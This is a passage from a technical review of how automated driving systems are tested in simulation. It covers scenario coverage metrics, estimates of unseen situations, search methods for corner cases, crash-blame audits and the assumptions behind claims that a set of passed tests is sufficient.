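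A test can improve as its coverage falls. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, simulated pedestrians beside a 99-metre road, some moving at random and others planning their moves. When there were few pedestrians, those better able to plan covered fewer situations because they achieved the test's aim sooner, which was to step into the vehicle's path while a collision could still be avoided. Each test ended as soon as a pedestrian did this.

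Tag-based coverage is meant for collections of recorded scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They gave each scenario tags such as "lorry" or "vehicle at the rear left" and calculated

coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories),

where *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, and the sum runs over all pairs. A pair counts in full once it has *n* examples. With 18 tags there were 180 pairs, and every one had at least ten examples, so the collection scored 100% for *n* = 10. For *n* = 100, the published counts work out at about 97%. The thinnest pair was a lane change by the ego vehicle while another vehicle moved to the right, with 12 examples.

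The 18 tags describe only the type, position, relative speed and movements of vehicles. None describes rain, darkness or the shape of the road, so a collection filmed entirely on dry, sunny days could have the same score. The formula also checks each tag on its own within a category. A cut-in by a lorry and a cut-in with a car behind can both count as covered even if the collection has no cut-in by a lorry with a car behind.

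A classification tree does count the combinations. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, defined features of urban driving in formal logic, such as "the ego vehicle is at a junction for at least 80% of the time". They arranged the features in a tree, so that lane changes, for example, appear only under roads with several lanes. Each permitted combination of features is one class. The researchers ran 100 simulations of five minutes each and analysed them from the viewpoint of every vehicle in turn, which gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. The score depended on which branches of the tree they counted:

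| Features counted | Classes seen |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all conditions | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| The full tree | 26% |

The roads-and-signs score reached 100% after about 12,000 segments, but the full tree still had 3,702 missing classes at the end. More of the same driving would fill them slowly, because 15 of the 175 observed classes of roads and road users contained three quarters of all segments. Overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads. Some of the missing classes may be impossible. Schallau and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the number of combinations because checking which ones could really occur did not seem feasible. A score of 26% could therefore mean that the test set was poor, that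 the total included impossible classes, or both.

### Newer ways to count

Recent studies have tried to reduce the manual labour or to measure coverage against real traffic. Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator with 17,000 recorded in six US cities. They drew 18 typical patterns of two to five vehicles by hand and used a program to search for them in the graph of each scene. Together, the patterns accounted for 62% of the road users.

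Comparing the two sets is more informative than that total. A car moving out from in front of another at a junction appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. A vehicle following one car while overtaking another appeared in 15.2% of the real scenes and 1.8% of the simulated ones. A developer can respond to such gaps by simulating more of the underrepresented situations, but the method cannot reveal situations that are absent from both sets.

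Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, automated the labelling of driving scenes. They used 90,000 short scenes recorded by a fleet of automated vehicles, and 68 categories of traffic conflict from a large US study of human drivers. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene. A fine-tuned vision-language model takes 69 seconds, and SCOUT, a smaller network that imitates that model using data the vehicle has already computed, takes 7 seconds.

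SCOUT's speed comes with some loss of accuracy. Averaged over the categories, it found 79% of the conflicts in the reference labels, and 82% of the conflicts it reported were in those labels. Such errors matter most for rare categories. A labeller that wrongly reports a type of conflict in one scene in a thousand would report it 90 times in 90,000 scenes, even if it never occurred, and the category would count as covered.

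In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) attaches to each test result a list of the high-risk conditions with too little evidence, so that readers don't have to rely on one percentage. The trial used 1,000 camera frames and a pedestrian detector, not simulated scenarios. Two of the frames showed night scenes and three showed glare. A criterion that requires one example per condition would count night and glare as covered, but Hüger's protocol requires the report to state that the evidence for them is weak.

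### How a test set reaches 100%

*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) reports 100% coverage from 1,024 simulated runs using scenario code written by an AI model, compared with 68% for scenarios written by hand and 82% for scenarios from templates. The parameters were the vehicle's speed (7 bins) and the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed (5 bins), angle of approach (8), distance from the vehicle (9) and moment of appearance (6).

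Chandra Shekar and Arab calculated the coverage of each parameter's bins separately and averaged the results. Nine runs could have achieved the same 100%, because no parameter has more than nine bins. The five parameters have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 possible combinations of bins, and 1,024 runs can cover at most 6.8% of them. Two of the parameters describe a pedestrian or cyclist, but half of the runs had neither as the main hazard. The other 512 runs can cover at most 3.4% of the combinations.

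The study also reports that the runs covered 87% of the combinations it classed as critical. Since there were only 1,024 runs, it can have classed at most 1,177 combinations as critical, or 8% of the grid. This selection may be sensible, but the 87% figure depends on how the researchers made it.

Wider bins would have produced a score of 100% without changing the method of counting. Two bins per parameter give only 32 combinations, and 1,024 evenly spread runs would almost certainly fill them all. The same runs could therefore be correctly scored at 100% or at less than 7%, depending on the method of counting and the width of the bins.

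De Gelder and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with categories. About 75% of the recorded driving time belonged to at least one of their ten categories. In the remaining quarter, there was often no other vehicle nearby, or none that fitted a category. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the coverage to 100%. They note that the two categories "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also cover everything, while leaving out what the other vehicles did.

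A coverage percentage is most useful for showing a developer which cells are empty. It can be interpreted only alongside its list of bins, and even then it is not a failure rate, because it doesn't account for how often each cell occurs in traffic.

### Whether the list of categories is complete

Every score so far is calculated against a list that the tester supplied, so leaving a type of situation off the list cannot lower the score. Hauer and colleagues treat the problem of missing types as a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which someone wants to know how many football cards to buy to fill an album. Here the cards are samples of real driving, and a full album is a complete list of scenario types.

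Their method has four steps:

1. Assign each recorded sample to a type and calculate how often each type occurs.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with an assumed frequency *p*, and scale the others down so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate random draws until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared. Repeat this many times and note the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions.
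4. Compare that number with the samples actually collected. If the collection is larger and contains nothing new, conclude that no type with frequency *p* or more is missing.

For a single type the answer needs no simulation. The chance that it fails to appear in *S* independent samples is (1 − *p*)^*S*. Setting this to 5% gives

*S* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

or roughly 3/*p*. Roßberg and colleagues applied the coupon-collector method in 2025 to the categories their neural network had formed from highD. The table sets both groups' simulations beside the formula:

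| Samples needed for 95% confidence | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Hauer and colleagues, 15 fairly common types | 2,991 | 29,966 |
| Hauer and colleagues, 30 types, some very rare | 46,007 | 47,876 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 64 categories | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 128 categories | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 253 categories | 35,773 | 39,144 |

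So if the known categories are common, about 3,000 samples are enough for a category that makes up one sample in 1,000, and about 30,000 for one that makes up one in 10,000. For one in 100,000, the formula agrees with the figure from Roßberg and colleagues in the previous section. The figure for Hauer and colleagues' list of 15 types was 11% higher, and the formula doesn't account for the difference.

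In the rows with much larger numbers, the known types determine how many samples are needed. The simulation stops only when every type has appeared, and the rarest known types in Hauer and colleagues' list of 30 have a frequency of 1 in 10,000. One such type requires 29,956 samples. Five require about 45,800, because all five have to appear, and that would account for nearly all of the 46,007. The imaginary type at 1 in 1,000 has almost no effect on the total.

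This is an odd feature of the method, since nobody doubts that the known types exist. It also means that, by this test, no collection is complete until every known category has appeared at least three times. A category with one example in a collection of *R* samples has an estimated frequency of 1/*R*, so it needs about 3*R* samples. Roßberg and colleagues used 9,841 segments for training, and a category with only one of them would require about 29,500. Their selection of about 14,000 segments is large enough for *p* = 1 in 1,000 if the network sorts it into 64 categories, but much too small if the network sorts it into 128.

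The rare known categories still matter, and Roßberg and colleagues advise setting *p* below the frequency of the rarest one. A tester who already knows several kinds of situation that occur once in 10,000 samples has little reason to assume that the unknown kinds are all ten times as common.

Both studies also assume that the samples are independent and representative of real traffic. Successive segments of one car's drive are not independent, so 3,000 samples from the same traffic jam provide much less information than 3,000 independent ones. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that about a third of the segments preceded a lane change to the left, a third preceded one to the right and a third preceded neither. This helps to train a network, but "one in 1,000" then refers to the balanced selection and not to motorway traffic. A scenario that occurs in one in 10,000 three-second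 segments comes up about once every eight hours of driving, which is not especially rare for a driver.

### The share of driving that is still unseen

The guarantee from the coupon-collector result depends on when the tester wrote the list. If the tester fixes the list first, then collects 2,995 fresh samples and all of them fit it, everything outside the list makes up less than 0.1% of driving, with 95% confidence. The formula applies because "anything not on the list" is a single category.

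If the tester instead builds the list from the samples, adding each new kind of situation as it turns up, the guarantee holds only for one kind at a time, and many rarer kinds can add up. If 1,000 kinds each make up one sample in 10,000, together they account for 10% of driving. Each has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 samples, so the tester would on average miss about 740 of them, or 7.4% of all driving, even though any single kind ten times as common would probably have appeared.

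The network of Roßberg and colleagues could not have revealed such a gap, because it assigns every segment to the nearest of a fixed number of categories and so counts a new kind of situation under an existing category.

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, measures the missing share directly. If *n*₁ is the number of categories that appear exactly once in *N* samples, then

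unseen share ≈ *n*₁ / *N*.

To see why, suppose we remove one sample from the collection. Its category will be missing from the rest exactly when that category appeared only once. The fraction of samples whose category appears only once therefore estimates the chance that the next sample will belong to a new category. In the example, about 222 of the rare kinds would appear exactly once in 3,000 samples, and 222/3,000 is 7.4%, which matches the share that the tester missed.

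The tester does not need to assume a frequency *p* or guess how many categories exist. The estimate requires independent samples from the operational distribution, so it works for recorded driving but not for a suite assembled by hand. It is also too low when *n*₁ is zero. For example, if every category in 3,000 samples appears at least twice, the estimate is 0%, although a small share of the distribution may well be unseen.

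Like every percentage in this section, this estimate depends on how the categories are defined. If the only category is "driving on a motorway", the estimate is zero after two samples. If every exact set of vehicle movements is its own category, each appears once and the estimate stays at 100% however long the recording runs. Useful categories fall between these extremes and are narrow enough that the ADS behaves much the same way throughout each one. Their boundaries therefore depend on the ADS, and recordings of traffic alone cannot show where to draw them.

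## Searching for corner cases

Where an ADS fails depends on how it works, so developers have to run it to find out. Testing random scenarios finds failures slowly because most of the scenarios are easy. Developers therefore take corner cases from crash records and near misses, alter recorded traffic to make it more dangerous, or have a program choose new scenarios based on the results of earlier runs.

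### Crash records and altered recordings

A crash report describes a situation that at least one driver failed to handle. *SoVAR* (2024) rebuilt such reports as simulated scenarios and used them to test Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo caused more than six times as many collisions in the rebuilt crashes as in a comparison set where the ego vehicle had the same task but the other vehicles followed random, plausible paths. Language models have made the rebuilding fast. *SAFE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produces a scenario from crash data within 25 seconds. In tests of three driving programs, the first violation came after one to three scenarios.

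Near misses rarely lead to a police report, but they appear in dashcam videos, and Li and colleagues describe methods that extract the road layout and the vehicles' movements from such footage. But most of these crashes and near misses involve human drivers, and an ADS can fail where a person would not. In one case from *DynNPC* (2024), two cars collided and stopped ahead of the ego vehicle. The perception software drew overlapping boxes around them, which made it hard to estimate the distance, and the ego vehicle hit them.

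A developer can also start from an ordinary recording and change what one vehicle does. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a neural network trained to predict traffic generates several paths for a nearby car, and each in turn replaces the recorded path. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) lets the user choose the type and timing of the collision. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model drafts a formal description of a dangerous event, and a program looks for the smallest change to the recorded scene that produces that event. The road and most of the traffic stay real, but these methods can vary only recorded scenes.

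Automated search depends less on past events. The interview study *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) concludes that search is better at finding unknown critical cases, but that someone then has to check whether they are realistic and relevant.

### Scoring a run

A search program needs information on how close each run came to failing, because a "pass" alone doesn't indicate which scenarios to try next. A criticality measure turns the record of a run into a number for how dangerous the run was. A common choice is the time to collision (TTC), the gap *d* divided by the closing speed *v*. The score of a run is the lowest TTC while the vehicles are getting closer, and a crash scores zero. In the first cut-in example, the score was about 2.4 seconds, because the closing speed fell along with the gap once the ADS started to brake.

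TTC misses some obvious dangers. If the ego vehicle follows 2 metres behind a lorry at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite. But if the lorry brakes at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle has 0.8 seconds before it hits the lorry. A search that looks only for low TTC can therefore overlook tailgating.

Other measures cover some of these gaps. One is the deceleration needed to avoid a crash, *v*²/(2*d*), although it is also zero in the lorry example. For crossing traffic, testers can use the time between one road user leaving the point where the paths cross and the other reaching it. The driver model in UN Regulation No. 157 checks whether the vehicle could stop if the car ahead braked hard, which does detect tailgating. Nearby vehicles are easy to count, but Li and colleagues point out that dense traffic moves slowly, which can make it safer.

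### One search, step by step

Suppose an ADS reacts a little too slowly, braking the ego vehicle at 6 m/s² half a second after another car is 30 centimetres into the ego vehicle's lane. The tester doesn't know this and lets a program vary the closing speed and the gap at the moment the other car is that far into the lane.

The program starts with four random scenarios, runs them and calculates their scores. It keeps the two with the lowest TTC, swaps their values to make two new scenarios, and runs those. It then makes a small change to the worst result and runs that too:

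| Run | How the program chose it | Closing speed | Gap | Lowest TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 20 km/h | 25 m | 4.00 s |
| 2 | Random | 30 km/h | 40 m | 4.30 s |
| 3 | Random | 50 km/h | 35 m | 2.00 s |
| 4 | Random | 40 km/h | 20 m | 1.18 s |
| 5 | Speed from run 3, gap from run 4 | 50 km/h | 20 m | 0 (crash) |
| 6 | Speed from run 4, gap from run 3 | 40 km/h | 35 m | 2.65 s |
| 7 | Run 5 with a smaller gap | 50 km/h | 18 m | 0 (crash) |

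Run 5 reveals a real fault. Under the European Commission's rule for cut-ins, a vehicle closing at 50 km/h has to avoid the crash if the TTC is above 1.41 seconds when the other car enters the lane. In run 5 it was 1.44 seconds. In run 7 it was 1.30 seconds, so the rule doesn't require the vehicle to avoid that crash. But both runs have the same score, so a program that rewards low TTC won't rank run 5 above run 7.

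At this closing speed, the ADS causes an avoidable crash only at gaps between about 19.5 and 23 metres. If the program picked gaps at random between 5 and 60 metres, one run in 16 would fall in that range. The search reached it in its fifth run because danger rises steadily with closing speed and falls steadily with the gap, so the program could use each score to choose what to try next.

### Other ways to choose the next scenario

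The example is a small evolutionary search, or genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the most dangerous scenarios, combines them and makes random changes. *DriveFuzz* (2022) used random changes guided by measures of driving quality, and found 30 new bugs in two driving systems and three in the simulator. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) searches first for conflicts between vehicles and then for collisions. Evolutionary search relies on the assumption that combining two dangerous scenarios tends to produce a more dangerous one. Li and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed, and that the search may never reach the most dangerous scenario.

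A surrogate model is a statistical model that quickly estimates a scenario's score from the runs so far. The program can use it to score thousands of candidates, then simulate only those with the worst predicted scores. After the seven runs above, a surrogate would predict danger at high closing speeds and short gaps. If the ADS also failed to detect motorcycles more than 50 metres away, the surrogate would probably predict that long gaps were safe, so the search would rarely test them.

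*Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that spreads its search across the scenario space. It uses past results to estimate where failures are likely and draws a batch of new scenarios from that estimate. Before running them, it moves them away from each other and from earlier runs. The search stops when the neighbourhoods around all the runs fill a chosen share of the space. This rule assumes that every scenario in a neighbourhood has the same result as the run at its centre.

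The search above chose starting values, whereas reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that sets how another car steers and accelerates at every moment. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, first trained a generative model on recorded city traffic so that its cars would move plausibly. They then trained it further in the simulator, with rewards for approaching the ego vehicle and a bonus for a collision. Their system, CARS, selects the attacker from the nearby cars again at each step, and it changed attackers in 12% to 16% of runs. It uses only one attacker at a time, so it doesn't produce coordinated threats from two cars.

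Language models can run the loop themselves. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, had a small model write ten scenarios at a time for two cars on a sunny multi-lane road in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario gave both cars a speed and a position around the ego vehicle for six successive periods of ten seconds. A larger model saw the latest results and gave new instructions whenever progress stalled. Ghazal and colleagues ran the whole search ten times at each of two speed settings for the ego vehicle:

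| | Ego vehicle at 97 km/h | Ego vehicle at 77 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios run | 4,493 | 4,498 |
| Collisions | 4,093 (91%) | 4,070 (90%) |
| Collision rate of an evolutionary search | 78% | 81% |
| Collision rate of a language model without feedback | 52% | 76% |

The driver under test was CARLA's built-in autopilot, so these rates are little evidence of how a commercial ADS would perform. It is also unclear how much the larger model helped. At the higher speed, the small model's scenarios led to a collision 93% of the time without the larger model's guidance and 91% with it, but the comparison isn't fair because guidance came only when the search was going badly. The evolutionary search produced more collisions per hour of simulated driving on average, but a few of its runs accounted for much of that lead.

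The number of collisions is also a poor measure of the number of faults. Ghazal and colleagues counted about 405 distinct scenarios among the roughly 409 collisions per search at the higher speed, but they treated two scenarios as distinct if either car had a different position or speed band in any of the six periods. A single fault could account for hundreds of them. Li and colleagues report that DoppelTest, another search tool, produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but only four of the crashes were really different. The rest varied in objects that had no effect on the ego vehicle.

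### False rejection and false acceptance

Li and colleagues use three sets to describe what a search should produce. *NS* contains the scenarios that the vehicle should handle safely, given its design and ODD. *GS* contains the scenarios that the test method can generate. *CS* contains the critical scenarios that the method selects from *GS*. Ideally *GS* would equal *NS*, but no method can generate every scenario. A realistic aim is for *GS* to lie inside *NS* and for *CS* to include the hardest scenarios in *GS*.

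In the cut-in search, run 5 is inside *NS* and run 7 is outside it. A tester who counts run 7 as a failure of the ADS makes a false rejection, which means blaming the vehicle for a situation it could not have handled. False rejections can lead engineers to look for faults that don't exist, or make a good system look worse than a poor one that had easier tests.

False acceptance is the opposite error, in which a vehicle gets credit for a pass that shows nothing about its ability. Li and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a merge at the same speed. The cars can collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 metres or less. If the ego vehicle starts 50 metres away and the other car at a random distance between 0 and 100 metres, an ADS that ignored the other car would still pass 80% of the tests.

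Li and colleagues require tests that the vehicle would fail if it kept its speed, so that a pass shows it reacted. They also warn against checking for safety alone, because a vehicle can avoid collisions by stopping unnecessarily.

Making scenarios harder reduces false acceptance but increases the risk of false rejection. The best tests are therefore close to the boundary of *NS*, so the tester has to know where it is. Li and colleagues calculate this boundary for simple conflicts between the ego vehicle and one car that has priority. They argue that in more complex traffic, working out whether a safe response exists can be as hard as designing an ADS.

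### Who caused the crashes

Li and colleagues collected several audits of who caused the crashes that test methods produced. The table shows two more of these audits alongside the earlier results for AV-Fuzzer and for cars with constant speeds. The CARLA Leaderboard, in the last row, is a public benchmark for driving systems.

| Source of the scenarios | Crashes | Not the fault of the ADS |
|---|---|---|
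| Other cars with random starts and constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, random starts | 104 | 25 (24%) |

*AuthSim* (2025) used reinforcement learning to control the other cars. Depending on the setup, it produced 256 to 290 crashes, of which 5.9% to 36.7% were not the fault of the automated driving system.

*DiaVio* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 240 hours of testing in the first row revealed no bugs. As in log replay, the other cars could not respond when the ego vehicle slowed down for good reason. AV-Fuzzer's cars could respond, but its search rewarded danger without checking which vehicle caused it.

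*Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with DoppelTest, which has the ADS under test drive every car in the scenario. If two of the cars collide, at least one copy of the ADS must have made a mistake. Huai and colleagues found 123 violations in Apollo that revealed bugs, and sorted them into eight types. Because no car drives worse than the ADS itself, the search never tests how the ADS responds to a speeding or distracted driver. Each car also received the exact positions of the others, so the tests did not test perception.

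Checking crashes by hand is slow. *DiaVio* reports that two of its researchers took three days to assess 211 violations from AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz. A language model they had trained on real accident reports took two hours and assigned blame correctly in 94% of cases. By comparison, always blaming the other car would have been right for 79% of the AV-Fuzzer crashes. The model still got about 13 verdicts wrong, and each error could hide a real fault or report a false one.

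### Telling an unavoidable crash from a failure

The simplest way to filter out crashes that the ADS did not cause is to apply a rule to the crash itself. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) excludes crashes in which an object suddenly appears within the vehicle's safety zone or another road user hits the vehicle from the side or behind. Such rules are easy to automate, but they can also exclude crashes caused by the ADS's mistakes. For example, if the ADS brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits the vehicle, the second rule removes the crash from the results.

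A more careful method is to check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided a collision. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* calls a scenario avoidable if the vehicle could have taken some path that stays on the road and avoids any contact with others, except being struck from behind. The path must follow the vehicle's original actions until a reaction delay has passed. The search for this path uses the attacking car's future movements, which a driver wouldn't know, so the study also tests whether a fixed braking response that doesn't use that information would have been enough.

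Ghazal and colleagues classed a collision as avoidable if, at any point in the two seconds before it, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. By this test, 40% of the collisions were avoidable with the ego vehicle at 97 km/h and 80% at 77 km/h. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and the test can count unavoidable collisions as avoidable, because a vehicle can't use 5 metres of free space that appears a tenth of a second before impact.

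A third option is to replace the ADS with a reference driver and run the scenario again. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the ADS should have too. Xiao and colleagues did this with three models: the one in UN Regulation No. 157, a Japanese model of a careful driver, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances. They compared CARS with three other ways of generating crashes, and these are the shares of crashes that each reference model would have avoided:

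| Generator | UN model | Japanese model | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21% | 36% | 15% |
| SafeSim | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| CARS | 89% | 80% | 97% |

Braking would therefore not have prevented most of the crashes from the three older methods, even with a careful driver. All three reference driver models avoided 74% of the CARS crashes and none avoided 2%, so the classification of the remaining 24% depends on the model. The CARS result was stable over seven repetitions with different random seeds, so the disagreement comes from how the models define a careful driver and not from chance.

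No calculation can settle how careful the reference driver should be. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) argue that an automated driving system (ADS) should tolerate some misbehaviour by other road users. But they know of no method that completely defines an operational design domain (ODD), so the line between a weakness of the ADS and a situation outside its ODD remains vague.

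### What the filters can hide

After seeing these audits, a developer might run only scenarios with a known solution. This removes many false rejections but can also remove important hazards.

The filter may fail to find a solution that exists. Li and colleagues warn that a reference driver or solver can miss scenarios that the vehicle should handle but the reference cannot. The three models that Xiao and colleagues used can only brake. When the team tested CARS on German roundabouts, the share of crashes that the UN model could avoid fell to 58%, and steering might have prevented some of the rest. Conversely, the expert driver that *From Attacks to Curricula* uses to decide whether a scenario is solvable has perfect perception, so it can solve scenarios in which no real sensor would have detected the danger in time.

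A crash may also become unavoidable because of what the ADS did earlier. Suppose it drives past a row of parked vans at 50 km/h and a child steps out 10 metres ahead. Under the braking assumptions in the Commission's rule, it needs about 20 metres to stop, so a filter that only assesses what happens after the child appears will discard the scenario as unavoidable. At 30 km/h it would have needed 8 metres, so the mistake was driving too fast past the vans, and a search with this filter would never report it.

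Unavoidable crashes also differ in severity. In run 7 of the cut-in search, a vehicle that brakes as promptly as the Commission's rule assumes would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 16 km/h, while the slow ADS hits it at 28 km/h. Discarding the run because the crash was unavoidable would remove evidence that the ADS reacts too late.

Requiring realism involves a similar trade-off. Without this requirement, a search can produce useless crashes in which cars jump sideways. *KG-ASG* (2026) requires generated traffic to be plausible, physically possible and consistent with traffic rules, but real drivers break those rules. Xiao and colleagues classify acceleration or braking above 7 m/s² as infeasible, although many modern cars can brake harder than that on a dry road. If a developer discarded every scenario above this limit, the ADS would never be tested behind a car making a full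 emergency stop.

A realism filter that accepts only behaviour similar to recorded traffic can also exclude much of what the search is supposed to find. The German motorway recordings, for example, contained no collisions or near-collisions. It is safer to keep doubtful scenarios and label them. Engineers can then examine crashes that only one reference driver avoided, or rare behaviour by other cars, without counting them as failures.

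### When a search finds nothing

When one of these searches finds no failures in a new version of the ADS, the strength of that evidence for safety depends on how good the search is at finding failures that exist. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* compares three search methods on the same ADS and the same stretch of road. Random search found 3.2 collisions on average, an older learning-based method found 7.6, and the paper's new method found 12.0, although the ADS was equally safe each time.

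Even the same method can give different results when repeated. The ten evolutionary searches that Ghazal and colleagues ran at the higher speed averaged 162 collisions per simulated hour, with a standard deviation of 69. Finding a fault that causes a crash in only a few scenarios depends even more on luck.

The measure also determines which failures a search can find. *DynNPC* found 20 distinct patterns of ADS violations. Twelve were collisions with other vehicles. In four others the ego vehicle got stuck, in three it crossed a line illegally, and in one it ran a red light. A search that looks only for low TTC could miss the eight patterns without collisions, since a stationary vehicle on an empty road has no TTC.

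Some collisions also can't be predicted from the scores of neighbouring scenarios. In the *DynNPC* case with the overlapping boxes, a slightly different position of the two stopped cars might have kept the boxes apart and let the ego vehicle stop comfortably. The TTC would then be high in all the neighbouring scenarios, and a search that follows low scores would move away from the failure. Running more simulations helps only if the program uses some of them to test scenarios that look safe.

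Finally, a search can find failures only within the range of scenarios that the tester defines. Ghazal and colleagues used two other cars in sunny weather, so their method could not have found a fault that appears only in rain or with a third car. A search also doesn't produce a failure rate by itself, because its scenarios don't follow the distribution found in real driving. If it finds no failures, a different measure or a larger budget might still find some.

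## What a passed test says about scenarios that were not run

A passed run shows that one version of the software handled one concrete scenario once. To say anything about the scenarios nobody ran, a tester has to assume that some of them would have ended the same way. Every coverage percentage depends on this kind of assumption, and so does the rule Ge and colleagues use to decide when to stop their search.

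The assumption has four common forms. Suppose an ADS passes the cut-in with a starting gap of 30 metres:

| Assumption | What the pass is taken to settle | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios in a bin have the same result | Every gap in the bin, say 25 to 35 m | The boundary between pass and fail runs through the bin |
| The safety margin changes at a bounded rate | Every gap within a calculated distance of 30 m | The ADS switches abruptly to another manoeuvre |
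| Passing a harder case implies passing easier ones (rationality) | Every gap above 30 m | The ADS makes a worse choice when it has more room |
| Passing a manoeuvre implies passing it from its intermediate states (determinacy) | Every test that starts from a state the run went through | The response depends on how the vehicle got there |

*t*-wise coverage extends the first form furthest. Tu and colleagues point out that it treats tests as equivalent if they share the values of only *t* parameters. In the nine-run table for pairwise coverage, the first run uses a car and a short gap, by day on a dry road. If it passes, the tester counts "day and dry" as covered for long gaps and lorries too.

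### From a margin to a range of safe gaps

A measured margin supports a more precise claim than a bare pass, as with the cut-in at 30 metres that ended with the cars about 8 metres apart. Let *m* be the smallest distance between the cars during the run, and suppose that it changes by at most *L* metres for each metre of starting gap. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz continuous. If another run starts with a gap that differs by *d* metres, its margin is at least

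*m* − *L* × *d*,

so the cars can't collide as long as *d* is less than *m* / *L*.

With *L* = 2, the margin of 8 metres rules out a collision for every gap between 26 and 34 metres. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines coverage as the verified share of the scenario space's volume. If the gap can range from 5 to 60 metres, this run covers 8 of 55 metres, or 15%. *ModelGuard* (2021), which applies similar reasoning to check models in use, notes that the total volume gets harder to calculate as the number of overlapping regions grows.

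The safe range around a passed test shrinks near the limit of what the ADS can handle. In the example, the margin equals the starting gap minus 22 metres, so a passed run at 23 metres shows only that gaps within half a metre of it are also safe. But each new run can be three times closer to the limit than the last, so nine well-placed runs are enough to cover every gap from 22.01 to 60 metres. This example has only one parameter, and the number of runs needed grows quickly as more are added.

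The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that this kind of guarantee allows no violations, whereas other statistical methods leave a small share of cases unprotected. If the samples are random, however, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

Now suppose the planner has two responses to the cut-in. It brakes if the gap is below 32 metres. At 32 metres or more it moves into the next lane and overtakes, which is safe only if the gap is at least 35 metres. The ADS therefore crashes at every gap between 32 and 35 metres. The run at 30 metres is unchanged, with a margin of 8 metres, so every gap up to 34 metres still counts as safe under the calculation.

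Just below 32 metres the margin is 10 metres, and at 32 metres it is zero. If the drop happened over one centimetre, *L* would have to be 1,000, and the run at 30 metres would guarantee a pass only within 8 millimetres of 30 metres. But the drop happens at a single point, so no finite *L* is large enough. Estimating *L* from test results doesn't help, because across runs below 32 metres the margin changes by only one metre per metre.

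The same exception appears outside driving. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a theoretical paper on programs that predict how an environment behaves, proves a coverage guarantee for functions with a bounded rate of change. The guarantee does not apply at a wall in the environment, where the rate of change is unbounded.

Testers can look for switches directly. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a test at both edges of every bin and at any "safety-relevant kinks", where feasible. This works if an engineer wrote "overtake from 32 metres" into the planner. A neural network's thresholds are not written down, so testers have to find them by running it.

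A proof that a set of tests is sufficient therefore needs assumptions about the ADS. Hungar's *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage* derives a coverage criterion from assumptions about how the system works internally and how to express the safety of a situation mathematically. If these assumptions hold, passing a set of tests that meets the criterion is enough to establish safety in the simulator. In 2021, Hungar was still implementing and testing the procedure for choosing those tests. Experiments are needed to determine whether real driving software satisfies such assumptions.

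### Passing a hard case and failing an easier one

Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems for rationality. Apollo, Autoware, and the Carla and LGSVL simulators' own autopilots are modular, with separate software for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, are end-to-end AI systems, which rely on neural networks to get from sensor data to driving.

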